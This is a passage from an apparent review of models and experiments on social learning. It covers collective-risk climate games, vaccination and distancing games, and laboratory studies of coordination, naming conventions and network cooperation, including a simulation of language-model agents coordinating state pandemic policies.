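The risk must also be high enough. In the group of six needing three, contributing isn't worthwhile at any level of participation if the risk is below about 29%. In the group of 100, contributing is never worthwhile at this cost, even if failure is certain to bring disaster.

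These calculations assume a very large population in which no one makes mistakes. Santos and Pacheco also modelled populations of 50 in which players sometimes copied the wrong person or switched at random. Chance could then carry the population over the lower threshold, and when the risk was high, the population spent most of its time with cooperators in the majority, wherever it had started. Like the proofs about mistakes in the coordination game, this result describes the long run, which a large population can take a very long time to reach.

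Most versions of the model hold the risk fixed while behaviour changes. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lets both the risk and the cost respond to the level of cooperation. The population could still end up with everyone free-riding, depending partly on its starting level of cooperation.

### Many small agreements or one global one

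Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements may work better than a world summit, especially on regional issues with high risk and a demanding target. Networks could increase cooperation further. Santos and Pacheco simulated 500 players on a network where a few belonged to many groups of different sizes. When the risk was high, the share of cooperators settled at a higher level than in a population of identical groups. Well-connected contributors did well in large groups, where a fixed target is easier to reach, and members of small groups copied them.

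The model has a serious limitation when applied to the climate because each group in it faces its own disaster. Six players who reach their target are safe whatever the rest of the population does. That is realistic for neighbouring countries that share a polluted lake, but a region that meets its emissions target still suffers if the rest of the world misses its own. If 100 countries form small groups but disaster depends on their total effort, a country whose contribution decides whether its group meets its target may still have no effect on whether disaster occurs.

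*Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2019) addresses this difficulty more directly by modelling benefits from which nobody can be excluded. Countries provided more of the public good when they could form many coalitions instead of a single inclusive one, and they sometimes reached a stable agreement that included everyone. The proposed explanation is that several coalitions give countries more examples from which to recognise what they would gain by cooperating further. The paper leaves the exact conditions under which this happens to future research.

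### Local and global sanctions

Small groups also have an advantage when players can set up a body to punish free-riders. Vítor Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco added this option in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (2013). In their model, some players contribute to the target and also pay for a sanctioning body, which fines those who don't contribute if enough players pay for it. In one version each group has its own body, and in the other a single body covers the whole population.

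A modest fine can make up for a low risk. In the group of six that needs three contributors, if half of the others contribute, a risk of 0.2 makes a contribution worth about 0.06, less than its cost of 0.1. A fine of 0.05 for not contributing raises the total incentive to about 0.11, which is more than the cost. But the fee creates a new social dilemma, because a player who contributes without paying the fee earns more than one who does both.

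Vasconcelos and colleagues found that local bodies led to widespread cooperation and helped most when players perceived the risk as low. A single global body brought marginal improvements at best.

Later models varied the type of incentive. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared rewards, fines and mixtures of the two. Local bodies that only gave rewards worked best, whether their incentives were fixed or flexible. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025), a group forms an institution only if enough members agree, and they then vote on whether it should reward or punish. This produced more cooperation than earlier designs, again mainly at low risk. *Revenue-feedback and the institutional governance of global risky commons* (Pacheco, Garrido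 and Fernández Domingos, 2026) extended this research to feedback from institutions' revenue.

All these bodies are locally made institutions, so local learning alone does not explain the improvement. Players learn whether to support an institution by copying others, but the modeller has already given them one that works and whose fines they can't escape. Finding out whether countries can create such bodies requires evidence from actual climate governance.

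### Paying to find out the target

Players in these models know how many contributors their group needs, but nobody knows exactly how much warming would make the loss of an ice sheet irreversible. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) model this kind of uncertainty by drawing the target at random for each game and letting players pay to learn it.

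Uncertainty about how many contributors are needed is enough to greatly weaken the incentive to contribute. In the model, groups have eight members, and contributing costs 0.1 of the stake. If all members know that the group needs four contributors, contributing can be worthwhile at any risk above about 34%. If every target from zero to eight is equally likely, a contribution has a one in nine chance of being decisive, however many others contribute, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 90%.

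Information about the target is worth at most the cost of contributing, because a player can always contribute without it and the most it can save is a pointless contribution. In the simulations, information that cost a tenth as much as a contribution raised groups' success at nearly every level of risk. When it cost as much as a contribution, few players bought it, and groups could do worse than when information was not for sale.

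When buyers shared the information with their groups, cooperation took hold at lower risk. Sharing also let players free-ride in a new way, by waiting for someone else to buy. Buyers did worse than these free-riders at low risk but could do better at higher risk, because groups without a buyer often failed.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues then let players on a network share the information. Fewer players bought it, but groups usually succeeded more often. Random errors in what players shared did little harm. False reports that no contributions were needed did much more harm, especially when they came from highly connected players, whose false reports could be up to three times as damaging as those from other players. Players who bought the information limited the spread of false reports by sharing correct information, so free-riding on them also left the population less protected against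 false reports.

Groups recovered once the false sources were gone, but this could take a few thousand generations. In each generation, every player gets one chance to revise on average. If countries reconsidered their policies once a year, that many generations would take thousands of years.

### Copying what is common

The players described so far copy those who do well. People also copy what is common, and may need to see a behaviour several times before they consider adopting it. Sociologists call this complex contagion. *Social learning with complex contagion* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2024) combines complex contagion with copying higher earners in a population where anyone can meet anyone.

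A player considers switching only if the share of its partners making the opposite choice exceeds a threshold drawn at random. If that share is *y*, the player considers switching with probability *y*^*γ*. It then compares earnings and is more likely to switch if the other choice earns more. When *γ* is 1, the model reduces to ordinary proportional imitation, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears. When *γ* is above 1, players usually need more exposure to the other choice before they consider switching.

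With *γ* = 2, both universal cooperation and universal defection are stable. Suppose the cost is 2 and the strength of imitation is such that defectors who consider switching do so 35% of the time, and cooperators who consider it do so 65% of the time. If 80% of the population cooperates, a defector considers switching with probability 0.8², or 64%, and a cooperator with probability 0.2², or 4%. Of every 1,000 players who get the chance to revise, about 45 switch to cooperation and 21 to defection, so cooperation spreads even though defectors earn more.

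If more than 65% of the population cooperates at the start, everyone ends up cooperating, and below that level nobody does. Conformity can therefore preserve existing cooperation, but it makes cooperation harder to start. If the cost of cooperating is high enough, everyone ends up defecting regardless of how many cooperate at the start.

The size of the benefit *b* again makes no difference, so conformity would protect a costly custom that barely helps anyone just as well as one that prevents a disaster.

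Cooperation can also last when *γ* is below 1, but for the opposite reason. Players then need little exposure to a behaviour, so rare behaviours get disproportionate attention. With *γ* = 0.5 and the same payoffs, the population settles at about 22% cooperators from any mixed starting point. This may be enough to sustain a practice, but not to meet a target that requires most of the population to cooperate.

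### When concern itself is learned from others

The collective-risk model takes the perceived risk as given, but people often judge how serious a problem is by how worried others seem, especially if they have little direct experience of it. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026) models how this affects a society's priorities.

Their population consists of two groups of equal size, such as supporters of two parties, and two issues that compete for priority. People learn about one issue, such as climate change, mainly from others. They learn about the other, such as the economy, more from their own experience. The share of a group that is concerned about an issue moves gradually towards a target:

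target = (1 − *s*) × *I* + *s* × *f*(*X*)

Here *I* is the issue's actual severity, between 0 and 1, and also the share of people who would be concerned if everyone relied on their own experience. The weight on social learning is *s*, and *X* is the level of concern people see around them. The function *f* is an S-shaped curve that exaggerates majorities, so people who see 55% of others concerned respond as if the share were higher.

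What people see depends on how much they learn from the other group. For the first group,

*X*₁ = (*C*₁ + *ρC*₂)/(1 + *ρ*),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two groups' levels of concern. If *ρ* is 0, people learn only from their own group, and if *ρ* is 1, they give both groups equal weight. The last step compares average concern about the two issues. The probability that society gives priority to climate change is 1/(1 + e^((*C*_economy − *C*_climate)/*σ*)), where a small *σ* makes society respond sharply to small differences in concern.

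In the main example, both issues have a severity of 0.75, *s* is 0.9 for climate change and 0.4 for the economy, *ρ* is 0, and *σ* is 0.25. One group starts with 55% concerned about climate change and the other with 45%. If *f*(*X*) is *X*³/(*X*³ + (1 − *X*)³), a common curve of this shape, concern settles at these levels:

| | First group | Second group | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about climate change | 97% | 8% | 53% |
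| Concerned about the economy | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A majority is concerned about climate change, but the probability that it gets priority is only about 22%, although it is as severe as the economic issue. A ten-point difference between the groups has grown to almost 90 points because people mostly listened to their own group. On the economy, personal experience kept the groups' views similar.

The bias appears abruptly once reliance on social learning passes a threshold, which is about 0.76 with this curve and these starting points. Below the threshold, both groups become concerned and climate change gets slightly more than an even chance of priority. For milder problems, with severity below 0.5, the bias reverses, and strong social learning can give an issue too much priority.

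Learning from the other group also has a threshold. If *ρ* is 0.2 from the start, the groups do not divide. Once they have divided, raising *ρ* from 0 to 0.2 changes almost nothing, while raising it to 0.5 brings both groups to a high level of concern. Programmes that bring supporters of different parties together could therefore seem to fail for a long time before they have a large effect.

Yoon and Yang compare the model with American surveys from 2007 to 2024. About 60% of adults worried about global warming, but only about 35% called climate change a top priority for the government, against about 75% for the economy. The model reproduces this gap, but they chose its parameters to illustrate the mechanism rather than to fit data. Media coverage and party leaders could produce the same gap. The model also assumes that people who rely on their own experience judge severity correctly on average,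 which is doubtful for climate change, since its worst effects are distant or still to come.

The result on timing matters most for problems that grow. When Yoon and Yang let the severity of the socially learned issue rise gradually from 0 to 1, people's priorities lagged behind, and they lagged further the more people relied on social learning. At the highest reliance they tested, the issue was still a minority priority even after its severity had reached the maximum, because hardly anyone was concerned at the start and people kept learning from one another that there was little to worry about. Yoon and Yang see the same conditions in the early stages of a pandemic, when the virus is invisible, feedback is delayed and few people have been ill.

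## Models of epidemics in which people copy or respond to others

A vaccine protects the person who takes it, so getting vaccinated is less of a sacrifice than cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. But each further person gains less from the vaccine as more people become immune, because the disease is less likely to reach them anyway, whereas a convention such as a shared word becomes more useful to each speaker as more people adopt it. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* argues that success can undermine voluntary programmes, because the risk of infection falls towards zero while the perceived risk of the vaccine stays the same.

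### The vaccination game

The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the number of people an infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If *R*₀ is 5 and 80% of people are immune, four of those five infections don't happen, and each case leads to only one more. If more than 80% are immune, the disease dies out. In general, the threshold for this herd immunity is an immune share of 1 − 1/*R*₀.

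Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, worked out the coverage that results if parents consider only their own child's interest. Suppose a share *p* of newborns receive a fully effective vaccine and the disease has settled at a steady level. The result follows in four steps:

1. At a steady level, each case causes exactly one new case, so the share of the population that can still catch the disease must be 1/*R*₀.
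2. Without any infections, that share would be 1 − *p*, the share who were never vaccinated. An unvaccinated person's chance of going through life without catching the disease is the ratio of the two, 1/(*R*₀(1 − *p*)).
3. The lifetime risk of infection without the vaccine is therefore 1 − 1/(*R*₀(1 − *p*)), which falls as coverage rises.
4. Let *r* be the perceived cost of the vaccine relative to the cost of infection. Parents vaccinate as long as the risk of infection exceeds *r*, so coverage stops rising when the two are equal, at *p* = 1 − 1/(*R*₀(1 − *r*)).

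For *R*₀ = 5, the formula gives these results:

| Perceived cost of the vaccine, *r* | Coverage | Unvaccinated people who catch the disease | Share of the whole population who catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.8 or more | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Self-interested parents vaccinate too few children to reach the 80% target whenever the vaccine seems to carry any risk. If it seems safe, they fall only slightly short.

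Bauch and Earn also concluded that vaccine scares tend to reduce uptake more for very infectious diseases such as measles. By their formula, this holds for severe scares, in which the vaccine seems about as dangerous as the disease or worse. Coverage then falls to zero from a level that is higher for more infectious diseases. But in a milder scare that raises *r* from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 18 percentage points if *R*₀ is 5 and by only 6 if it is 15.

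They found that coverage is hard to restore even after fears have mostly faded. Suppose a scare raises *r* from 0.1 to 1.5 when coverage is 78%. A parent who stops vaccinating avoids a perceived vaccine risk of 1.5 and accepts an infection risk of 0.1, a gain of 1.4. Once the scare is over and nobody vaccinates, a parent who starts again avoids an infection risk of 0.8 and accepts a perceived vaccine risk of 0.1, a gain of only 0.7, which shrinks to zero as other parents resume vaccinating.

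### Waves of refusal and return

The parents in this game know *R*₀ and how many others vaccinate. In 2005, Chris Bauch replaced their calculation with proportional imitation. As *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model* explains, his parents belong to a population in which anyone can meet anyone, and they copy other parents' decisions about newborns. If *x* is the share who vaccinate and *I* is the share of the population currently infected, then

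rate of change of *x* = *k* × *x*(1 − *x*) × (*mI* − *r*),

where *k* is the speed of imitation and *m* is how strongly parents react to current cases. Vaccination spreads when there are enough cases for *mI* to exceed *r*, and declines when there are fewer.

This can produce waves of disease and vaccination. High coverage makes the disease rare, so parents who don't vaccinate seem to do better and others copy them. The disease doesn't return immediately, because children who can catch it accumulate only as fast as they are born. When it does return, parents go back to vaccinating, but too late for the children already exposed. Imitation also adds a delay, since people can copy only what they encounter. At 99% coverage there are so few refusers that behaviour changes about 25 times more slowly than at 50%, given the same difference in payoffs. Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The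 Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, note that the waves tend to be large when the perceived risk of the vaccine is high.

Imitators of this kind can never eliminate a disease, because once there are no cases, refusing the vaccine is always better for them than accepting it. *The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices* adds a health service that informs parents about the disease and the vaccine. Its information dampens the waves and, if influential enough, leads everyone to vaccinate. The health service doesn't force anyone, but it can observe the whole population, so parents who use its information are no longer learning only locally.

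### Copying within a network

*Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks* (Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2011) simulates a flu-like disease in which people decide each season whether to get vaccinated. After each season, each person compares results with one other person and may copy that person's choice. The better people are at copying success, the further vaccination coverage falls below the level that rational self-interest would produce.

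This happens because good imitators copy whoever did better, regardless of how much better. An unvaccinated person who stays healthy has done slightly better than a vaccinated one, who paid for the vaccine. An unvaccinated person who falls ill has done much worse. If people always copy anyone who did better, vaccinated people copy every healthy unvaccinated person they meet, and unvaccinated people who fell ill copy every vaccinated person they meet. The numbers switching each way balance only when half of the unvaccinated fall ill, however cheap the vaccine is. With *R*₀ = 2.5, that happens at about 45% coverage. People who weighed the costs and risks would reach 58% if the vaccine cost a tenth as much as the illness, and herd immunity would require 60%.

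In network models, people copy only their contacts, and the effect on vaccination coverage depends on the cost of the vaccine. Refusal mostly endangers the refusers' own contacts. If the vaccine is cheap, refusers in a small cluster catch the disease and go back to vaccinating before refusal spreads far, so coverage stays high. If it costs more, vaccinated people are quicker to copy a healthy refuser, so clusters of refusers grow and merge. Fu and colleagues found that coverage drops sharply once the cost passes a critical level. According to R&D World, the spread of refusal through a network can turn a small local outbreak into an epidemic four times as large.

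Ndeffo Mbah and colleagues found that imitation can also create clusters of unvaccinated people in which relatively large outbreaks occur despite high overall coverage. Suppose *R*₀ is 5 and a town has ten districts of equal size, nine with 95% coverage and one with 25%. The average is 88%, well above the 80% target. But if people in the district with 25% coverage mostly meet one another, each early case there still leads to almost four more.

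Imitation doesn't always reduce vaccination coverage. *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) changes the formula for how likely people are to switch their vaccination choice after comparing results. In this model, coverage comes close to the best level for society if people are open-minded enough about switching.

### Distancing and masks

People vaccinate once or occasionally, but they can start or stop distancing on any day. In *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic* (2010), Timothy Reluga calculated how self-interested people would distance if they could foresee the course of the epidemic. Without a vaccine, someone who avoids infection this month may still catch the disease next month, which limits the benefit of distancing. In his model, distancing never spared people more than 30% of the harm of infection, and it helped them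 most when *R*₀ was around 2. Distancing is more worthwhile when a vaccine is expected soon, because people need to avoid infection only until it arrives.

Traulsen, Levin and Saad-Roy (2023), in *Individual costs and societal benefits of interventions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used simpler models in which the overall risk stays fixed and people copy those who do better. One set of their numbers suits a cloth mask, which protects others more than its wearer. The entries give a person's relative risk of infection from an encounter:

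| | The other wears no mask | The other wears a mask |
|---|---|---|
| **Wears no mask** | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| **Wears a mask** | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Putting on a mask lowers the wearer's own risk by 0.5 if the other person has no mask, but by only 0.1 if the other person has one. If both put one on, each person's risk falls by 2. What people do depends on the cost of wearing a mask divided by the general level of risk, which combines how common the disease is with how harmful it is:

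| Cost divided by risk | Who wears a mask | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Everyone | Everyone wears one |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Some people (half of them at 0.3) | Everyone wears one |
| 0.5 to 2 | Nobody | Everyone wears one |
| Above 2 | Nobody | Nobody wears one |

Self-interest therefore conflicts with the common good only at intermediate levels of risk. When the danger is great enough, people protect themselves without any rule. By then, however, an epidemic may have been growing for some time. This model cannot show that growth because its level of risk is fixed.

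The burden also falls unevenly. In an example from Traulsen and colleagues, two people interact, and distancing has a cost of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Only the second person distances. Both are better off than if neither did, but the first benefits without distancing. People who are more vulnerable or who can stay at home more easily would therefore do most of the distancing.

### When protection becomes a convention

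The same distancing example comes close to being a coordination game. When two people meet, a person's risk is 1 if neither distances, 0.9 if only the other does, 0.2 if only that person does, and 0.01 if both do. Distancing therefore lowers a person's own risk by 0.8 if the other doesn't distance and by 0.89 if the other does. If the burden of distancing is equivalent to a risk of 0.9, distancing is never worthwhile, but at 0.85 it becomes worthwhile once more than about half of the people one meets are doing it too. A small subsidy or an easier way of working from home could then make distancing self-sustaining where people would otherwise leave it to others.

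The drawbacks of a behaviour can also change as it spreads. Traulsen and colleagues mention that people may shun those who wear masks or those who don't, depending on which is usual. *Co-evolution of Vaccination Behavior and Perceived Vaccination Risk* (2022) studies a similar effect for vaccines. If people's view of the vaccine's risk changes with uptake, vaccination can become a game like the stag hunt, in which joining in benefits a person only if enough others do too.

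Getting vaccinated can become more attractive as others do it when coverage is low, but less attractive when coverage is high. Suppose *R*₀ is 5 and the perceived risk of the vaccine is 0.9 − *p*, where *p* is the fraction of people vaccinated, so that the vaccine seems safer as more people take it. If fewer than about 13% of people are vaccinated, the vaccine seems worse than the risk of infection and uptake falls to zero. Above 13%, uptake grows. Up to about 55%, each new vaccination reassures others by more than it lowers their risk of infection. Beyond that, it lowers their risk by more, and growth stops at 77%, when the disease has become so rare that it no longer seems riskier than the vaccine. Reassurance has made vaccination spread by itself, but coverage still falls short of the 80% needed for herd immunity.

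### Regions that copy one another's rules

Towns, counties and states also learn from one another. *Paradoxes in the co-evolution of contagions and institutions* (St-Onge, Burgio and colleagues, 2023) models a population of many equal groups, each with one of four levels of rules. The first level does nothing, the second halves transmission, and the fourth cuts it to a quarter, but each level is more burdensome than the last. Groups are more likely to move up or down a level if the groups already there are doing better on average, counting both infections and the burden of the rules. The rules are locally made institutions, but the groups compare themselves with the whole population, so they know more than local learners would.

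When the disease was very infectious, groups that copied slowly ended up with far fewer infections. A group that has just tightened its rules still has the infections it caught under the old ones, so strict rules look useless at first, and fast copiers abandon them before they work. In the main simulations, groups typically kept their rules for about two recovery periods under fast copying and 200 under slow copying. If recovery takes a week, those periods are about two weeks and almost four years. However, the slow groups had a larger first wave before they adopted stricter rules.

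When groups copied each other slowly, a more infectious disease could cause fewer infections in the long run, because the greater threat made strict rules worthwhile and more groups adopted them. But only fast copying ended a disease that could barely spread, because groups that kept changing their rules never went without any for long enough to let the disease recover.

Groups also left the effort to others. Groups without rules always had fewer infections than they would have had if no group had rules, and the strictest groups always had more than they would have had if every group had been as strict as they were.

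### Separate and coordinated decisions

*A game theory analysis of decentralized epidemic management with opinion dynamics* (Lindamulage De Silva, Lasaulce and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure what is lost when regions decide separately. In its model, each region chooses how strictly to control the disease and how much to influence public opinion, balancing health against social and economic costs. The price of anarchy is the total cost of these separate decisions divided by the total cost of a plan chosen for all regions together. It is 1 if deciding separately adds no cost, and a value of 1.5 would mean that separate decisions cost 50% more than the joint plan.

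Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, simulated coordination without a central planner. They gave each of several American states a language-model agent, which received data on the epidemic and exchanged messages with the others. In the main version, the agents could decide how many travellers arrived from another state each week, but couldn't reduce the total. The researchers then used a model of the disease to calculate the results for April to December 2020.

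With five states, total infections were 25.7% lower and deaths 34.0% lower than under the states' actual policies. A simple rule based on expert experience reduced infections by less, and random changes made things worse. With 20 states, the agents prevented more than 2.6 million infections and 25,000 deaths in the simulation.

These figures do not isolate the benefit of coordination, because Shi and colleagues compared their agents with the policies that separate governments had adopted, but not with the same agents deciding without messages. The agents also had an advantage over any government, because they received figures for how many people would travel in the coming weeks. The simulation assumed that travellers would follow the schedule, which would be hard to enforce between American states.

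A second version gives clearer evidence of what goes wrong when regions fail to coordinate. Every two weeks, each agent could halve arrivals from one state it considered dangerous, and some of the people turned away went to other states instead. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. Nobody was diverted when all the agents restricted the same state, but they didn't always manage to do this, even though they could communicate. The main version avoided the problem because it changed only the timing of travel, and infections fell in all five states. Choosing measures that don't push the problem onto neighbours may therefore matter as much as communication between governments.

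### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume a perceived risk without explaining where it comes from. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold* (Bauch and Bhattacharyya, 2012) tests an imitation model against records of two vaccine scares in England and Wales, but takes the rise and fall of fear as given. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) goes further by including vaccine-averse people, whose beliefs can be fixed or can change along with behaviour.

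People may also vaccinate without weighing the risks. *Beyond Rational Decision-Making* cites research on mothers who have their children vaccinated because "everyone else does". This habit could keep coverage high where the vaccination game predicts a decline. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* adds trust, misinformation and legal mandates as influences that a simple comparison of costs omits.

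Compliance can change during an epidemic too. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues point out in *Mechanics of Pandemics* (2026) that calculations of how well measures work together often assume that everyone complies equally and keeps doing so. In many societies, solidarity was broad at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic but later narrowed to like-minded groups.

When control measures are working, personal experience is a poor guide to the danger. In Bauch's model, every parent reacts to the true number of cases, but people who rely on what they see around them may see none. If one person in 1,000 is infected, someone with 100 contacts has about a 10% chance of knowing anyone who is ill. Contreras and colleagues warn that people can mistake this absence of illness for proof that the measures were an overreaction.

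## Laboratory experiments with people

The models do not show which learning rules people actually follow. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the network and the payoffs, limit what each participant sees and record every decision. They usually pay participants according to how well they do, so poor choices reduce their earnings.

### Large groups and the better option

A group can miss the better option even when nobody has a reason to oppose it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had students play in groups of 14 to 16. In every round, each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

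0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, compared with $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. When all members choose the same level, nobody gains by being the only one to switch, so any of the seven levels can become a convention. In the first round, almost a third of the students chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1, but by the tenth round 72% chose 1.

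A small doubt about each member is enough to cause this in a large group. Suppose each of 15 other students chooses 7 with a probability of 95% and otherwise chooses 1. All 15 choose 7 only 46% of the time, so a student who chooses 7 earns 66 cents on average, less than the 70 cents guaranteed by choosing 1. With a single, equally reliable partner, choosing 7 earns $1.24 on average. Group size also mattered in the experiment, where 12 of the 14 pairs who kept playing together settled on 7. Large groups can avoid the slide if they start small and gradually admit newcomers who can see what the group did before they joined.

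The game is unusually harsh, because the least cooperative member sets the payoff for everyone. A flood wall works this way, since it protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Choosing a file format is more forgiving, because the format still works with everyone else who uses it. When Alessandra Cassar (2007) had people play an ordinary two-option coordination game on networks where each person had four neighbours, they tended to agree on the better convention, most often on networks that combined local links with some long-distance ones.

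### Seeing only one's neighbours

Michael Kearns, Siddharth Suri and Nick Montfort tested whether people can solve a problem for a whole network while seeing only a small part of it. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (2006), 38 students each picked a colour and could change it at any time. They earned money if, within five minutes, nobody had the same colour as a neighbour in the network. Radio stations face a similar task when they have to avoid nearby stations' frequencies.

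The students solved most of the networks in time. They found rings with a few shortcuts easiest and networks with hubs hardest. Seeing the whole network helped them on ring-like networks but slowed them down on networks with hubs.

In a second study, *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (2009), Kearns and three co-authors asked 36 people to agree on one of two colours within a minute. Nobody earned anything unless all 36 agreed, but some would earn more from one colour and some from the other. The groups agreed in 55 of 81 runs. In 27 runs, the researchers gave the best-connected positions to a minority who all preferred the same colour. The group agreed in 24 of these, always on the minority's colour. Local adjustment can therefore produce agreement quickly, but the outcome may favour the best-connected people.

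Players in these games had a reason to care about the whole network because their pay depended on it. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, point out that earlier network experiments typically rewarded universal agreement or showed players the state of the population. Those experiments also limited players to two or three options with known payoffs.

Sensible local choices can also leave a network stuck. In the colouring game, a player who clashes with one neighbour may find that every other colour would also clash with at least one. The solution may require someone further away to change colour, but that person has no clash and so no reason to change. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis tried to overcome this with a little randomness in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017). They recruited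 4,000 people for 230 networks of 20 players. In 200 of the networks, three players were simple programs, or bots.

The bots usually picked the colour that clashed with the fewest neighbours. The most successful bots occupied central positions and picked a colour at random 10% of the time. With them, the median time to a solution fell from 232 seconds to 103. Bots that never chose at random, or did so 30% of the time, did not bring the same improvement. People with no direct link to a bot also benefited, because one player's change allowed others to change too.

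The bots needed no more information than the human players, so this is an improvement in local learning. But the researchers had to know the whole network to put the bots in central positions. The game also rewards any solution equally, and an occasional wrong colour does almost no harm. Random choices by a power company or a hospital would do much more.

### Inventing a shared name

Centola and Baronchelli's own experiment removed the reward for universal agreement. They recruited people online to play what was essentially the naming game. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face, and in each round two players typed a name for it at the same time. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know how many others were taking part.

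The network determined whether one name or several survived. In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, the players always settled on a single name, with everyone using it by rounds 20 to 22. In groups where each player had only four possible partners, on either a ring or a random network, an average of a third of the players were using the most popular name by the end.

Players with four partners did better at first. On the ring, half of the pairs in some groups matched as early as round 4, because people kept meeting the same partners and quickly agreed with them. But the resulting clusters each kept their own name, and the match rate never rose above 75%. Where anyone could meet anyone, early failures prevented such clusters from forming.

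Groups of 48 gave similar results, and one group of 96 in which anyone could meet anyone agreed in about as many rounds as the groups of 24. In the minimal naming game, a fourfold increase in population doubles the number of conversations each agent needs. One group of 96 is too little evidence that group size slows people less than it slows the agents in this model. The games lasted only about 30 rounds, so the divided groups might have agreed with more time.

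People can build conventions even with very limited means of communication. *The emergence of consensus*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Bruno Galantucci in which two people had to meet in one of several rooms on a screen. They could communicate only through a trackpad that distorted their drawings and kept them from writing, but they still developed a set of distinct signs.

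More information does not necessarily help people form conventions faster. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* (Mohan and Biro, 2026), pairs of people played a colour-matching game that researchers had earlier given to baboons. The pairs formed conventions more slowly when they knew more about the task or could see each other's screens. Pairs that combined an experienced player with a newcomer formed conventions faster than pairs of beginners, but did not reproduce the experienced player's old convention. People can therefore bring skill at coordinating to a new pair without bringing the convention itself.

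### Overturning an established name

Simulations of the naming game predicted that a committed minority of about 10% could replace a name that everyone uses. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this prediction with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name for a face, the researchers added people who always used the same alternative name.

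Minorities of 21% or less failed, and on average only 6% of the other players in those groups were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25% or more always won over most of the others. In one case, a successful attempt differed from a failed one in a group of the same size only by having one more committed member.

The threshold is higher than in the simulations because people remember more than one conversation. An agent in the minimal naming game drops the old name after one success with the new one. Centola and colleagues' participants behaved more like agents who choose the name that would have worked best with their last 12 or so partners. If 10% of the population uses the new name, the chance that at least seven of 12 partners used it is about one in 20,000. At 25%, the chance is about one in 70, which is high enough for some participants to switch and make the new name more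 common for everyone else.

Centola and colleagues do not regard 25% as universal. In their model, the threshold varies with the length of players' memory, and the players in the experiment had no emotional attachment to a name they had adopted minutes earlier. They also warn that governments could use the same mechanism by secretly placing paid participants in online discussions. The new name was no better than the old one, so the experiment shows how a minority can change a convention but not whether the change is an improvement.

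Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups that would benefit from abandoning an established behaviour. Participants' preferences gradually shifted away from the behaviour, but anyone who deviated from what others did paid a penalty. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would change. Many groups kept the old behaviour after it had become harmful. This happened even when members could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups changed when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits, which is more than people can learn from their neighbours' behaviour alone.

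### Cooperation on fixed networks

According to the *b*/*c* rule, networks favour cooperation if the benefit of a cooperative act divided by its cost exceeds the number of neighbours, *k*. Researchers could test this prediction in experiments on costly cooperation, and early results suggested that networks made no difference to cooperation.

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues had 400 students play the prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16, each with four neighbours on a grid. In 15 groups, the neighbours stayed the same for 25 rounds. In the other ten, they changed every round, which should prevent clusters of cooperators from forming. Cooperation began at about 70% in both versions and declined similarly. Stable clusters didn't form even where neighbours stayed the same.

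Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the test on a far larger scale, with 1,229 students in 42 Spanish schools. Of these, 625 played on a grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from two to 16. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from about 60% to about 30% on both networks, along nearly identical curves, although simulations had suggested that uneven networks like the second would be especially good for cooperation.

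Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) reached the opposite conclusion in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*. They placed 109 Yale students on rings with two neighbours each and made the benefit of cooperating six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high for 50 rounds when neighbours remained the same, but declined when the program reshuffled them every round.

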